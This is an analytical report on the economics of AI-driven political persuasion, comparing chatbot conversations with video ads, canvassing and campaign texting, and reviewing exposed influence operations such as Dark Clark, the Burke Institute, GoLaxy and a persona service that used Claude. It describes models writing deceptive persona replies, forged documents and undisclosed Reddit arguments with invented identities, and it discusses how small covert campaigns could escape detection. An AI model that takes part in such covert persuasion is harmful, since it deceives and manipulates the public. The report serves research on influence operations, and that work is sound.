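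Scammers can also be more selective than campaigns about whom they spend time on. They drop people who have little money, reply rarely or keep expressing doubts, and they know they have succeeded when a payment arrives. A campaign seldom learns whether someone's opinion changed, and it usually needs to persuade thousands of people, while a scammer can make a living from a few.

Even so, the syndicates had not handed the work over to models. All 34 insiders whom the researchers interviewed from late 2024 onwards used ChatGPT daily, mainly to translate, polish and draft messages that workers then sent. None described a model running the trust-building stage alone. Insiders said this was because trafficked labour was still cheaper than paying to use models.

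Timm and colleagues estimate that a scam worker costs 119 times as much as a model, but Gressel and colleagues describe workers who handle dozens of chats at once. If a worker handles thirty, the worker costs only about four times as much per chat, and a long conversation history or a more expensive model could eliminate the model's remaining cost advantage. The insiders' objection looks weaker at late-2026 prices, because a day of ten replies on Luna costs as much as ten seconds of a worker's time at $2.13 an hour.

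Scam syndicates keep people involved partly to avoid mistakes. They give the last stage, when victims hand over their money, to senior staff because a mistake there can waste weeks of work. A political campaign receives no such payment to cover skilled labour, so it could afford month-long conversations on a large scale only if the model handled nearly all of them.

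## Field tests of what it costs to get people talking

Chen and colleagues measured the cost of starting conversations with strangers by buying advertisements on Meta in February 2025 that invited people to talk to a chatbot. They spent $199.74 over five days. The advertisements reached 14,523 accounts and drew 650 clicks, which led to 55 conversations in which the person wrote at least one message. Each conversation cost $3.63 in advertising and about $0.05 in inference, or $3.68 in total.

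Only one account in 22 produced a click, and only one click in 12 led to the person typing a message.

### Paying people to talk

The team then tried two other ways of finding people. In March it ran a similar advertisement that offered $1 for having a conversation. The advertising cost $96.35 and the gift cards cost $168. In total, 102 people wrote at least one message, at a cost of $2.64 each, including inference. The offer more than tripled the share of the advertisement's viewers who typed something, from 0.38% to 1.24%. The advertising cost per conversation fell to 94 cents, but gift cards added $1.65.

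The third route was the survey panel Prolific. A conversation there cost about $2.39, including the participant's payment, Prolific's fee and inference.

The $1 offer attracted many people who only wanted the dollar. Of the 248 people who took the survey, 59% typed nothing to the chatbot, so at least 66 of the 168 gift cards went to people who had said nothing. Another 29 people stopped after one message. Each conversation in which the person wrote at least twice cost $3.67, almost exactly what a one-message conversation cost without payment.

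These tests are small. The unpaid route produced only 55 conversations, so by chance alone its true cost could be between about $2.80 and $4.90. A university ran the advertisements, and Chen and colleagues cite evidence that people respond more readily to universities than to other survey sponsors, so an unknown organisation might have to pay more.

In the invented campaign, recruiting people at Prolific's cost would raise the cost per lasting change from $110 to $124, and recruiting them at the unpaid advertisement's cost would raise it to $175.

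### From conversations to lasting changes

Chen and colleagues divided these costs by 5 percentage points to get a price per persuaded voter. That was roughly the effect that remained five weeks after the conversations in their first survey experiment. The price comes to $74 for the unpaid advertisement, $53 for the paid one and $48 for Prolific. The study has since appeared in the *Journal of Experimental Political Science*, and *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026) reports the published range as $48 to $75.

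The team compared this with YouTube advertisements that viewers cannot skip. Political practitioners told the researchers that such advertisements had recently cost about $50 per thousand views, or 5 cents per view. The video in the experiment had also produced a lasting effect of about 5 points, but the researchers assumed that only 1% of it would remain outside a survey. One viewer in 2,000 would then change their mind, at a cost of $100 per person persuaded.

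The $3.68 was measured. Nobody checked whether the people who arrived through Meta changed their minds, so the $74 is based on the assumption that they responded just like paid survey participants.

The researchers also estimated how many people each method could persuade. The total costs below follow from their figures.

| Method | People available | Lasting changes | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
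| Prolific | 110,000 active US users | 5,500 | $263,000 |
| Paid Meta advertisement | 130 million adults | 57,000 | $4.2 million |
| YouTube video, one month | 42 million viewers | 21,000 | $2.1 million |

The Meta row counts only people who write at least twice, so its cost per change is about $73 and not $53.

Chen and colleagues conclude that video is much easier to scale. This is plainly true for Prolific, where the campaign would run out of people. The case is weaker for Meta, where the chatbot produces about 440 lasting changes per million people who see the advertisement and the video produces 500. But the estimate for Meta assumes that half of all American adults would behave like the 8,253 people it is based on. Advertising platforms usually show advertisements first to the people most likely to respond, so the response rate would probably fall long before a campaign reached 130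 million people.

### One per cent for video, all of it for the chatbot

Chen and colleagues set the field discount, the share of a survey effect that remains in ordinary life, at 1% for the video and 100% for the chatbot. They took the 1% from the most pessimistic of the 12 experts they surveyed, because real campaigns often have minimal effects and experts tend to overestimate persuasion. They acknowledge that 100% may be too high for the chatbot.

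This choice determines the result. The table shows both prices recalculated using $3.68 per conversation, 5 cents per view and a lasting survey effect of 5 points for each method.

| Share of the survey effect that survives | Video | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (lowest expert) | $100 | $7,360 |
| 14% (median expert) | $7 | $526 |
| 60% (highest expert) | $1.67 | $123 |
| 100% | $1.00 | $74 |

The published comparison uses the top figure in the video column and the bottom figure in the chatbot column. In any single row, the chatbot costs about 74 times as much as the video, because a conversation costs about 74 times as much as a view.

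If G is the field discount and the two methods have equal effects in a survey, the chatbot is cheaper only when

**G(chatbot) / G(video) > 3.68 / 0.05 = 73.6**

Even if the chatbot's effect were as large outside the survey as in it, the chatbot would be more cost-effective than the video only if the video kept less than 1.4% of its own effect. If the video kept 14%, the median expert's estimate, the chatbot would cost ten times as much for the same effect.

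The chatbot would compare less favorably if the video advertisements were priced lower. According to Google's data, non-skippable advertisements cost $2.70 to $8.10 per thousand views. At those prices, the video costs $5 to $16 per lasting change even if only 1% of its effect survives. The practitioners' $50 is probably more realistic near an election, when campaigns bid against one another. But the team bought its Meta advertisements in February and March of a year without a national election, so it compared an off-season price for the chatbot with an election-season price for the video.

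Better chatbots could lower the required ratio. Models from mid-2025 had about 1.5 times the immediate effect of a short video about college tuition and 2.3 times that of an advertisement about the minimum wage. If those advantages lasted, the ratio would fall from 74 to 49 or 32, respectively. Prolific's cheaper recruitment could lower it further, to 21.

### Could a conversation hold up that much better?

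Chen and colleagues told the experts that a video had raised support for an immigration policy by 16 points in a survey, then asked how much of that effect would remain one day after someone saw the video as an unskippable YouTube advertisement. The median answer was 14%, or 2.2 points.

One reason to expect a conversation to keep more of its effect than a video is that a campaign also pays to reach people who ignore its video. If only one in ten people shown the video watches it, this alone accounts for a tenfold gap.

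People may also resist a chatbot less than they resist a person. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which a language model argued against participants' opinions, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. Participants who knew it was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more than those who believed it was a person, apparently because they saw little point in persuading a machine. If the same happens outside a study, a chatbot might lose less of its effect to resistance than a human persuader would. But few people have much at stake in when they exercise, and Chen and colleagues found no such difference on immigration.

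Door-to-door canvassing offers better evidence that conversations can work outside a survey. Chen and colleagues based their chatbot's instructions partly on training materials from earlier canvassing experiments. In one of these experiments, published in 2016, David Broockman and Joshua Kalla found that doorstep conversations durably reduced prejudice against transgender people. But those conversations were face to face, and closing a chat window is easier than walking away from a person.

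In the field test transcripts, by contrast, people recruited through Meta were less willing to engage with the chatbot than people on Prolific. The median participant in the survey experiments took four turns and wrote about 90 to 100 words, while the field test counted anyone who wrote one message. Hedrih adds that participants knew they were talking to an AI in a scientific study, which may have made it seem neutral. A stranger who meets a chatbot in an advertisement may be more suspicious.

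The dropout figures give a rough estimate of the chatbot's field discount. In the paid Meta test, 72% of the people who wrote once wrote again. If the chatbot had its full effect on them and none on the others, its field discount would be 0.72, and it would beat the video only if the video kept less than 1% of its effect. The true discount is probably lower, since people who write twice may still leave before the conversation ends.

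A tenfold or even twentyfold gap in the chatbot's favour is believable. A 74-fold gap is possible, but only if video has almost no effect, which would make video a weak comparison.

### Doors and phones

The $100 is the estimated cost of one traditional method, online video, but reports on the study tend to describe it as the cost of traditional campaigning. Examples include Hedrih and Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*. Canvassing and phone banks are more comparable to a chatbot because campaigns that use them are also paying for conversations.

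The cost per conversation of canvassing or phoning is roughly a worker's hourly cost divided by the number of conversations completed per hour. If a worker costs $20 an hour, a canvasser who completes five conversations in that time costs $4.00 for each, and a caller who completes eight costs $2.50. With the same lasting effect of 5 points, and nothing lost in the field, each lasting change would cost $80 by canvassing and $50 by phone. These invented figures fall in about the same range as the chatbot's.

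Unpaid volunteers would cost less, and professionals would cost much more. The canvassers from the British fundraising firm who competed against AI models earned £140 an hour. At five conversations an hour, that is £28 each.

A canvasser spends much of each hour walking between houses and knocking on doors that nobody opens, so the wage pays for recruiting people as well as talking to them. A chatbot does the talking for a few cents, but the campaign still has to pay someone, in this case Meta, to recruit people.

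Every method looks worse at changing which candidate people vote for. Chen and colleagues base their pessimism about video on a 2018 review by Kalla and Broockman of 49 field experiments on campaign contact in American general elections. The review's best estimate of the average effect on candidate choice was zero. With an effect of zero, a campaign cannot calculate a cost per lasting change, even if the conversations are cheap. Chatbots did move candidate choice by 2 to 7 points in survey experiments, but the researchers had paid people to listen. The range of $48 to $75 applies to opinions on a policy, not to votes in a presidential race.

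### Chatbots in the 2026 midterms

Campaigns in the United States have since tried AI conversations on a much larger scale, by text message. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes chatbots that can hold thousands of conversations a day using campaign-approved material. Campaigns use them to record what voters care about and sometimes to try to change voters' minds. Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate in West Virginia, uses them even though he says he is personally against AI.

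According to NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?*, a person nearly always writes and sends the first message, and the chatbot takes over when somebody replies. Recruitment costs can therefore be estimated from reply rates. The last column of the table assumes a price of 3 cents per text and excludes the chatbot firm's fee.

| Campaign or firm | Texts or people texted | Replies or conversations | Rate | Cost per reply |
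|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defend Our Courts, Wisconsin | 1.1 million people | Over 10,000 | 0.9% | $3.30 |
| Vector Political | 2.5 million texts | 20,000 to 30,000 | 0.8% to 1.2% | $2.50 to $3.75 |
| A midterm campaign | Not given | Not given | 1.7% | $1.76 |

The first row comes from Wisconsin Public Radio, which reported on a group that texted undecided voters in support of a judicial candidate. The second comes from NPR. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) attributes the third figure to CBS News.

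These costs are close to the $2.39 to $3.68 in the Yale test, even though the campaigns used a different channel. The match depends on the assumed price of a text. At 1 cent each, the campaigns' costs would be a third as high. Still, the match suggests that a few dollars per person is a reasonable estimate of R for a campaign that approaches strangers openly.

Marty Santalucia, a partner at Vector Political, also told NPR that 5% to 10% of people respond to the firm's texts, which is hard to reconcile with the firm's totals. The firm may text the same people several times, or it may not count replies that only ask it to stop. At 3 cents a text and one text per person, a 5% to 10% response rate would lower the cost per reply to 30 to 60 cents.

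Santalucia said that 10% to 20% of people who reply exchange ten or more texts with the chatbot. If that share holds in a campaign with a 1.7% reply rate, each conversation of that length costs between $9 and $18. If these conversations have a lasting effect of 5 points and shorter ones have no effect, each lasting change would cost about $180 to $350.

These figures don't show whether the chatbots persuaded anyone. Tadepalli looks for signs of AI persuasion in the election results and finds none. Republican campaigns did about 90% of the spending on AI-generated advertisements, yet polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. This is weak evidence about chatbots, because advertisements are a different medium and many things can make polls wrong. A chatbot's effect would also be far too small to notice. If 1.7% of the people a campaign texts reply, and 5% of those have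 a lasting change of mind, the campaign changes fewer than one mind per thousand people texted. If the entire survey effect lasted, 10,000 replies in Wisconsin would yield about 500 lasting changes of mind, which would cost $66 each at the assumed price.

Disclosure rules could raise the cost by discouraging people from replying. NPR reports that campaigns in North Dakota and California must reveal in their first message that a voter is talking to a virtual assistant. The Yale experiments suggest that disclosure wouldn't make the conversation less persuasive, but their participants had already agreed to take part, so the results don't show whether it would reduce replies.

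### The experiment on Reddit

A campaign can avoid paying for recruitment by going where people are already arguing. Researchers at the University of Zurich did this on r/changemyview, the Reddit debating forum that Olejnik also drew on. Their accounts posted replies meant to persuade users, without disclosing that AI had written them. The experiment caused an outcry when it became public in 2025, and the researchers abandoned plans to publish it.

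Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, reports that the accounts ranked at the 98th percentile of the forum's users for changing people's minds. In an earlier OpenAI test, contractors rated arguments that GPT-4o wrote in the style of the same forum, and the model reached about the 78th percentile. In the live test, the people who had posted the opinions judged the arguments.

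Some of the accounts used false identities, including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse, and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Although the forum's users had agreed to debate strangers, they had not agreed to take part in research or to receive invented testimony from software. Someone who answers a supposed rape victim may reveal painful experiences of their own. Researchers normally tell participants about a deception afterwards and let them withdraw, which is difficult when nobody knows who has read a public comment.

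Linch accepts that the study was unethical but argues that its dishonesty makes it more realistic, because people who use AI for illegitimate persuasion will lie too. That is a fair point about the messages, but it doesn't apply to the audience. People on r/changemyview have written out their reasons, asked for counterarguments and set aside time to read them. They may therefore be among the easiest strangers on the internet to engage, and a campaign would soon run out of them.

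The result also doesn't provide a value for the cost formula. A percentile only ranks the accounts against other users, so if most users rarely change anyone's mind, even a very high rank may mean a low success rate. A reader who says an argument changed their view may have conceded only a small point, and may have forgotten it a month later. The experiment is good evidence that recruitment can cost almost nothing in a few places, but it doesn't measure the cost per lasting change.

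### Chatbots people already use

General-purpose assistants have the largest free audience. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate that ChatGPT and five of its competitors had 121 million daily users in March 2025. A company that wanted to influence those users would pay nothing to recruit them, since they start the conversations themselves.

Smaller effects can therefore be worthwhile for a company that already has users. In the eight-week trial described earlier, an everyday assistant that slipped in arguments about basic income shifted agreement by an estimated 1 point, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. At that rate, an outside campaign that paid $3.68 per person would spend $368 for each person whose view changed. A company with 121 million users could change the views of 1.2 million people at almost no extra cost. Only a developer, or a government able to direct one,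 could do this, and the trial suggests that the assistant could lose some users as a result.

Ordinary political campaigns are trying to influence what AI assistants tell voters about them. WTOP's *How AI is starting to influence political campaigns* (2026) reports that voters now ask candidates whether something ChatGPT told them is true, and that campaigns use a monitoring service called Campsight to see such answers first. In *What Happened When Voters Used AI Search in the Texas Senate Primaries*, Gehrke describes audits of campaigns in New Jersey, Virginia and Tennessee in which simple steps gave campaigns somewhat more control over their message. Gehrke's newsletter gives the view of a campaign consultant, and consultants have an interest in selling such help. More control over a message also does not show that voters changed their opinions.

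### Who will spare ten minutes?

Felix Simon, who studies AI and news at the University of Oxford, thinks it is harder for AI to get people's attention than to persuade them. His earlier article, *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, pointed out that researchers had paid participants to talk to the models, and that people outside a study can avoid or discount information they dislike. Ben Tappin of the London School of Economics, who helped lead the *Science* study of 77,000 people, has raised a similar concern about his field's results. LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds* (2025) cautions that the conditions in which chatbots persuade best may be the hardest to achieve in real life.

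Most people who were paid a dollar to take the survey typed nothing, and most people who answer a campaign's chatbot stop replying before the tenth text. In the experiments, long conversations full of factual claims were the most persuasive, but busy people abandon conversations like that.

The usual reply is that habits are changing. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) notes that people increasingly use language models instead of search engines to find information. Gehrke says that AI answers now appear above the ordinary links and often fill the first screen on a phone, and that about 70% of election-related searches take place on phones. Someone who already asks an assistant about mortgages and medical symptoms may readily ask it about a ballot measure. Chen and colleagues also expect the risk to grow as more people use chatbots.

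But getting used to assistants they chose doesn't make people any more willing to talk to a campaign's chatbot that contacts them first. Stefanie Party, a voter in Cleveland, told NPR that she sometimes receives five political texts a day and can't tell who sent them. Jessica Alter of Tech for Campaigns, a group that helps Democrats with digital marketing, said that political texting worked until campaigns overused it, and she doubts that AI should be used to rescue a channel people already hate. If cheap chatbots lead more campaigns to send more texts, each campaign may find it harder to get a reply.

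## What exposed operations spent, did and achieved

Covert operators also struggle to get strangers to listen. In October 2026, OpenAI exposed two operations that dealt with this by working through news outlets and a research centre. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* describes one group working from Russia and one from Iran. Both used ChatGPT, but neither used it mainly to talk with the public.

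### The research centre with unwitting staff

OpenAI called the Russian operation Dark Clark, after Mia Clark, the invented head of the Social Research Center. According to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026), the centre claimed to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America and India's relations with the region. *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* (Lautman, 2026) reports that the operators used the Clark identity to hire, pay and direct researchers. The centre published more than 60 articles, many of them original research. OpenAI believes that the staff in Latin America did not know they were working for Russians.

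The group's political work was cruder. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) describes a case in Peru in which the operators claimed to have posed as Lima's education authority and told schools to hold events about Ukraine that mentioned Stepan Bandera, a nationalist whose memory divides Ukrainians and Poles. Matching stories appeared in the Peruvian and Polish press, some with a reaction from a Polish member of the European Parliament. In Bolivia, the group released a fake recording in which a water company employee said the government was about to cut off water to La Paz. The government issued a denial, Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western*.

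The operators mostly used ChatGPT to write internal reports to an unknown superior. In most cases, OpenAI didn't see them use it to create campaign content, though they did use it to help forge supposedly leaked documents and write scripts for recordings. Some of the reports covered wage scales and whom to hire or fire, so OpenAI concluded that the operators controlled the centre.

With salaries and managers to pay for, the operation would have saved very little from free inference.

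### A hundred articles and a lot of ignored comments

The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and pitched articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran to online publications. OpenAI found almost 100 articles published under those names in about a dozen outlets between July 2025 and October 2026, an average of six or seven a month. One outlet had nearly 2 million Facebook followers.

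The operators used ChatGPT to polish the articles and write the pitches. They also used it to produce batches of social media comments in English and Persian, which drew few likes, views or replies. They did much better when they published through an outlet that already had an audience than when they tried to attract their own.

However, a "placed" article may not have been approved by an editor. One of the outlets was the community section of Daily Kos, an American political site, where staff don't review posts before publication.

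The articles would have been cheap to generate. Huang and colleagues paid at most $4.34 per hundred misleading news articles. Darren Linvill of Clemson University told NPR that AI had helped the operators sound authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish their work. Musser's cost model does not include this gain in quality. OpenAI thought the activity looked like the work of a commercial firm acting for a client, but could not identify the firm.

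### The Breakout Scale

OpenAI rates operations on the Breakout Scale, which the researcher Ben Nimmo published through the Brookings Institution in 2020. The scale has six categories, and an operation moves up as its material spreads beyond the accounts that posted it.

| Category | How far the material spreads | Example from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One community on one platform | |
| 2 | Several communities on one platform, or one community on several | Iranian comments |
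| 3 | Several communities on several platforms | International Burke Institute (lower end) |
| 4 | Beyond social media, into news outlets | Iranian articles |
| 5 | Prominent people repeat it | Dark Clark |
| 6 | It leads to a policy response or other concrete action, or calls for violence | |

Few of the campaigns that OpenAI tracks rise above Category 1 or 2, and Dark Clark was the first it had rated 5. OpenAI cited fact-checks and official denials as signs of how far the material had spread. These are good signs of attention, but a high rating doesn't show that an operation changed opinions, because a government may deny a rumour that hardly anyone believes.

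The scale is also unsuited to campaigns that work through private conversation. The hypothetical campaign in these calculations lastingly changes the views of 2,500 people. If it did this through private messages on one app and nobody talked about it, it would stay in Category 1, along with spam accounts that no one reads.

### An institute with borrowed experts

OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) described a group of ChatGPT users in Russia who promoted the International Burke Institute, a supposed "expert community" with an address in Israel. The institute's website ranked countries on a "sovereignty index" that favoured Russia. OpenAI sampled 36 articles from the site and found that 34 were copied from other publications, some of them credited to the wrong author.

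The Council on Foreign Relations' *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations* reports that the institute listed at least three of the Council's current and former experts, none of whom had heard of it. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content*, reports that the list also included people who died before the institute existed. The institute insists it is a legitimate think tank. OpenAI found traces of a few real people in Israel who may have represented it, but could not determine how they were connected to the operators.

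Copying articles costs even less than generating them, and none of the website's articles came from OpenAI's models. The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write social media posts that linked to the site, and those posts typically got few views. A dozen associated Telegram channels did better, with roughly 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. Together they had at most about 240,000 followers, before removing duplicates and fake accounts.

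Dark Clark, the Iranian journalists and the Burke Institute all put their effort into looking credible to an audience that somebody else had gathered. Nimmo, then working for OpenAI, told NPR in 2024 that AI let operators produce more and translate better but didn't help them get the result in front of people (Michigan Public, 2024). Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI sees the same pattern across the 30 operations it has exposed in two and a half years, in which those that get material into real news outlets tend to reach further than those that rely on fake accounts.

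### Operations that answered people

The Burke Institute's operators wrote to individuals, using ChatGPT to draft replies to posts by real Substack users. The replies usually asked the user to follow the institute's channel, which made them closer to advertisements than to conversation.

OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) links another operation to China. The accounts behind it invented American and Chinese immigrant personas to encourage a real influencer who was already criticising the United States. The operators concentrated on one person with an audience and relied on that person for distribution, but they were reinforcing a view rather than changing one. In a related campaign about data centres and energy prices, OpenAI found no evidence of meaningful spread beyond the operators' own activity.

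The other is the commercial service that Anthropic exposed in 2025. According to The Hacker News (2025), it used Claude to run about 100 political personas on Facebook and X for clients in several countries, in at least four campaigns. Claude wrote replies in each persona's voice and language. It also decided when each account should comment, like or share, a job people had previously done. The operators kept a record of each persona's past exchanges and valued long-lived accounts over posts that spread widely. They had also prepared for people to accuse the accounts of being bots.

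This is the clearest public case of a model managing exchanges with real people for political clients, but it isn't a case of sustained persuasion. The personas engaged with "10s of thousands" of authentic accounts, a figure that includes any account they acted on, even if only with a like. The Hacker News doesn't report how many people answered or changed their minds.

The case does show how a service can divide its fixed costs among clients. If four clients shared the invented campaign's $50,000 in set-up and management costs, each campaign's cost per lasting change would fall from $110 to $95. Verifying 100 accounts at the average price for X would cost only $10.

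### What the GoLaxy documents promise

A research institute affiliated with the Chinese Academy of Sciences founded GoLaxy, a Beijing company, in 2010. Goldstein and Benson's *The GoLaxy Documents*, published through Vanderbilt University, is an archive of the company's leaked files. (Brett Goldstein of Vanderbilt is not the Goldstein who led the 2023 paper on automated influence.) The Record's *The GoLaxy papers* describes 399 pages in Mandarin, with plans for personas that study one person's profile and adapt to that person's replies. The documents include dossiers on 2,000 American public figures and at least 117 Republican members of Congress.

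If the system works as described, it can persuade people one to one. In a Salt Lake Tribune essay (2025), the two researchers wrote that GoLaxy was already running such operations, and Lawfare discussed campaigns aimed at Hong Kong's 2020 protests and Taiwan's 2024 election. Axios wrote more cautiously in *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) that the company "seems to be" using generative AI in this way.

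The caution is justified because at least some of the files are sales material. The Online Citizen's *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* (2026) describes them as pitches, apparently to senior leaders of the Academy. A company seeking money has an incentive to present a plan as a working product. GoLaxy denied the allegations, although parts of its website disappeared after *The New York Times* asked for comment. Defense One (2025) noted that nobody had publicly confirmed direct government control. A year later, Benson and Goldstein still wrote in *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas* (2026) that the firm "claims" to have worked for Chinese intelligence and the military.

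The documents are therefore good evidence of what GoLaxy wanted to sell, but only weakly suggest that any conversations with real people took place. Experiments also give little support to its sales pitch, because in most of them personal information has added very little to chatbots' effect.

Profiles may be more useful for choosing whom to approach. GoLaxy claimed to have filtered 180,000 Hong Kong Twitter users down to about 3,000 key people. Spending $500 on each of them would cost $1.5 million, which a government can easily afford. Cost per lasting change would make such a campaign look wasteful even if it succeeded, because that measure counts a legislator and an indifferent voter equally.

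### A propaganda site before and after it adopted AI

The takedown reports describe operations at one moment, so they can't show what AI changed. *Generative propaganda*, by Morgan Wack, Linvill and two colleagues, comes closer because it compares a site before and after its operators adopted AI. The site, DCWeekly, was linked to Russia and posed as an American news outlet. In September 2023 its operators began using an OpenAI model to rewrite other outlets' stories. As described earlier, output then rose and the articles stayed as persuasive as before.

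If the site had doubled its output with the same staff, labour per article would have halved. Cost per persuaded reader would have halved only if readership doubled too, and the study's survey experiment couldn't test that because the researchers supplied the readers. A comparison over time also can't separate the model's contribution from the effects of anything else the operators changed that autumn, such as their budget.

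DCWeekly's best-known success came from one false story rather than from the volume of articles it published. The story claimed that Ukraine's president had bought two yachts, and the BBC reported in December 2023 that members of the US Congress had repeated it. Much of the rest of the site was ordinary news that made it look genuine. Cheaply rewritten articles are useful for that purpose even if they persuade nobody.

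### Budgets from courts and leaks

Takedown reports seldom include budgets. Court filings and leaks supply a few, mostly for operations that relied on people.

The largest budget belongs to Project Lakhta, the Russian programme that included the Internet Research Agency. In 2018, American prosecutors charged the project's chief accountant and put its proposed budget at more than $35 million from January 2016 to June 2018. Facebook told Congress that up to 126 million people might have seen the agency's posts between January 2015 and August 2017. Dividing the budget by that audience gives 28 cents per person. In a 2018 report to the US Senate, the firm New Knowledge counted about 264 million likes, comments and other reactions on Facebook and Instagram, which works out to 13 cents per reaction.

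Both results are rough. The periods only partly overlap, and the budget also paid for work aimed at Russians, Ukrainians and other Europeans, so the cost per American was lower. But many of the 126 million may have only scrolled past a single post.

The Social Design Agency, a Moscow firm, helped run the campaign of cloned news sites that researchers call Doppelganger. Meta reported in 2022 that the campaign had spent about $105,000 on ads and that its pages and Instagram accounts had about 5,500 followers. In 2025, the research groups Check First, Reset Tech and AI Forensics estimated that the agency had spent a further $338,000 on Meta ads in the European Union between August 2023 and October 2024, and that the ads drew about 123,000 clicks.

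In a 2024 indictment, American prosecutors alleged that employees of the Russian broadcaster RT had secretly sent nearly $10 million to a company in Tennessee that paid well-known commentators. The company's videos had more than 16 million views on YouTube.

| Operation | Spending | Result | Cost per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Lakhta | $35 million | 126 million people reached | $0.28 |
| Project Lakhta | $35 million | 264 million reactions | $0.13 |
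| Doppelganger, to 2022 | $105,000 | 5,500 followers | $19 |
| Social Design Agency, 2023–24 | $338,000 | 123,000 clicks | $2.75 |
| RT and the Tennessee company | $10 million | 16 million views | $0.62 |

Covert operators seem to pay a lot for attention. The Social Design Agency paid about nine times as much per click as Chen and colleagues did in their Meta test, where a click cost 31 cents. The Tennessee company's views cost about 12 times the 5 cents that American campaigns pay for a YouTube advertisement. Both comparisons are rough, because the Tennessee figure leaves out views on other platforms, and the agency's advertisements led to articles and cartoons, while the test advertisement led to a chatbot. Clicks may also cost more in some countries than in others.

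If the agency had instead been recruiting people to talk to a chatbot, and one click in 12 had led to a message, as in the test, each conversation would have cost about $33. At that price, the cost per lasting change in the invented campaign would rise from $110 to $1,350.

None of these budgets can be converted into a cost per lasting change in opinion, because the effect on opinion is either unmeasured or too small to detect. In a 2023 *Nature Communications* paper, Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues matched Americans' survey answers to what those people had seen on Twitter in 2016. One per cent of users accounted for 70% of exposures to Russian accounts, and the researchers found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes or voting.

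Little is known about what operators spend on AI itself. Lautman cites a July 2026 investigation in which the group INPACT found invoices for ChatGPT and Claude subscriptions at Politology, a Russian network that grew out of Yevgeny Prigozhin's organisation. An earlier investigation had identified more than 60 of the network's operatives. At an assumed $20 a month each, subscriptions for 60 people would cost $14,400 a year, which is small compared with their pay. OpenAI found hints of a connection between Politology and Dark Clark but could not confirm one.

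### Who gets caught, and who is counting

An AI company sees only what people do with its own models. OpenAI noticed Dark Clark's reports and the Burke Institute's posts because the operators wrote them in ChatGPT, and it had to work out the rest from public traces. Operators also switch AI providers. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) linked an operation that Anthropic had exposed to an actor that OpenAI had removed the year before. Neither company would see an operation that relied on an open-weight model such as DeepSeek's, which GoLaxy appears to have used.

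The operations that get exposed may also be the more careless ones. The Burke Institute's site called Germany's "traffic-light coalition" the "Svetofor coalition", leaving the Slavic word for "traffic light" untranslated. A group with better editors might still be operating undetected. But investigators do catch some capable operators. Dark Clark was the most complex front that OpenAI had disrupted.

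Companies choose which cases to publish, and they have reputations to protect. Several of OpenAI's reports present its detection work favourably, and the June 2026 campaigns targeted OpenAI and American data centres, in which it has an interest. The findings may still be true, but outsiders can't check how many cases OpenAI left out.

Operators distort the record in the other direction, by exaggerating their results. Dark Clark's operators took credit for events they had nothing to do with, and OpenAI warned against taking their claims of impact at face value. In leaked files, the Social Design Agency claimed 33.9 million comments in the first four months of 2024. Thomas Rid, a historian of disinformation, read the files and argued in *Foreign Affairs* that the agency exaggerated its success to its funders, and that anxious Western coverage helped it do so. Inflated results make a campaign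 look cheaper than it was. If an agency claims ten times as many readers as it had, its reported cost per reader is a tenth of the true one.

### What the rarity of one-to-one campaigns tells us

No case described here shows a covert operation using a model to change the political views of large numbers of people through sustained private conversation. How strongly this suggests that there have been no such operations depends on how easily investigators would notice one.

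The record of exposed operations alone can't rule out that private campaigns make up a substantial share of all operations. Suppose none of OpenAI's 30 exposed operations had been private. If the 30 were a random sample of all operations, private campaigns could still make up as much as 10% of the total, because a sample of 30 would then miss them entirely about one time in twenty. If private campaigns were only a tenth as likely to be exposed as public ones, they could make up about half.

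Providers already find one-to-one manipulation in fraud cases, which suggests that they would notice some influence operations that use it too. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) includes several cases of romance scams. Digital Watch's *AI misuse in online scams involving OpenAI models* describes scams that built emotional engagement before asking for payment, including one in which a network used chatbots to promote a fake dating service to young men in Indonesia. Fraud is easier to find, though, because victims complain when they lose money, and someone who has been talked into a different opinion has nothing to report.

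Larger campaigns are also harder to keep secret. At the 1% reply rate typical of campaign texts, engaging 100,000 people means approaching 10 million. Some of them would post screenshots, and journalists or the platform would probably notice. A campaign aimed at 3,000 carefully chosen people could escape notice much more easily, especially if it used an open-weight model.

Cost is a simpler explanation for the rarity. An operator who can place an article in an outlet with 2 million followers has little reason to pay several dollars for each stranger who answers a message. Incentives inside these organisations probably also discourage one-to-one persuasion, because a private change of mind leaves operators with nothing to report. Dark Clark's operators could show their superiors press clippings and a politician's reaction.

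The absence of exposed cases is fairly good evidence that nobody has run a mass campaign of this kind on a major provider's models. It is weak evidence against small campaigns aimed at influential people, and it is little help in predicting what operators will do if recruitment becomes cheaper.

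## Projected cost per person to 2030

The conversations that Chen and colleagues bought through Meta cost $3.68 each, including five cents for inference. With a free model, each conversation would have cost $3.63 and each lasting change about $73 instead of $74. Cheaper inference could therefore save such a campaign at most 1.4%. Most of that saving would come in the first year, because even if inference prices fell only 3.4-fold a year, the five cents would shrink to one and a half.

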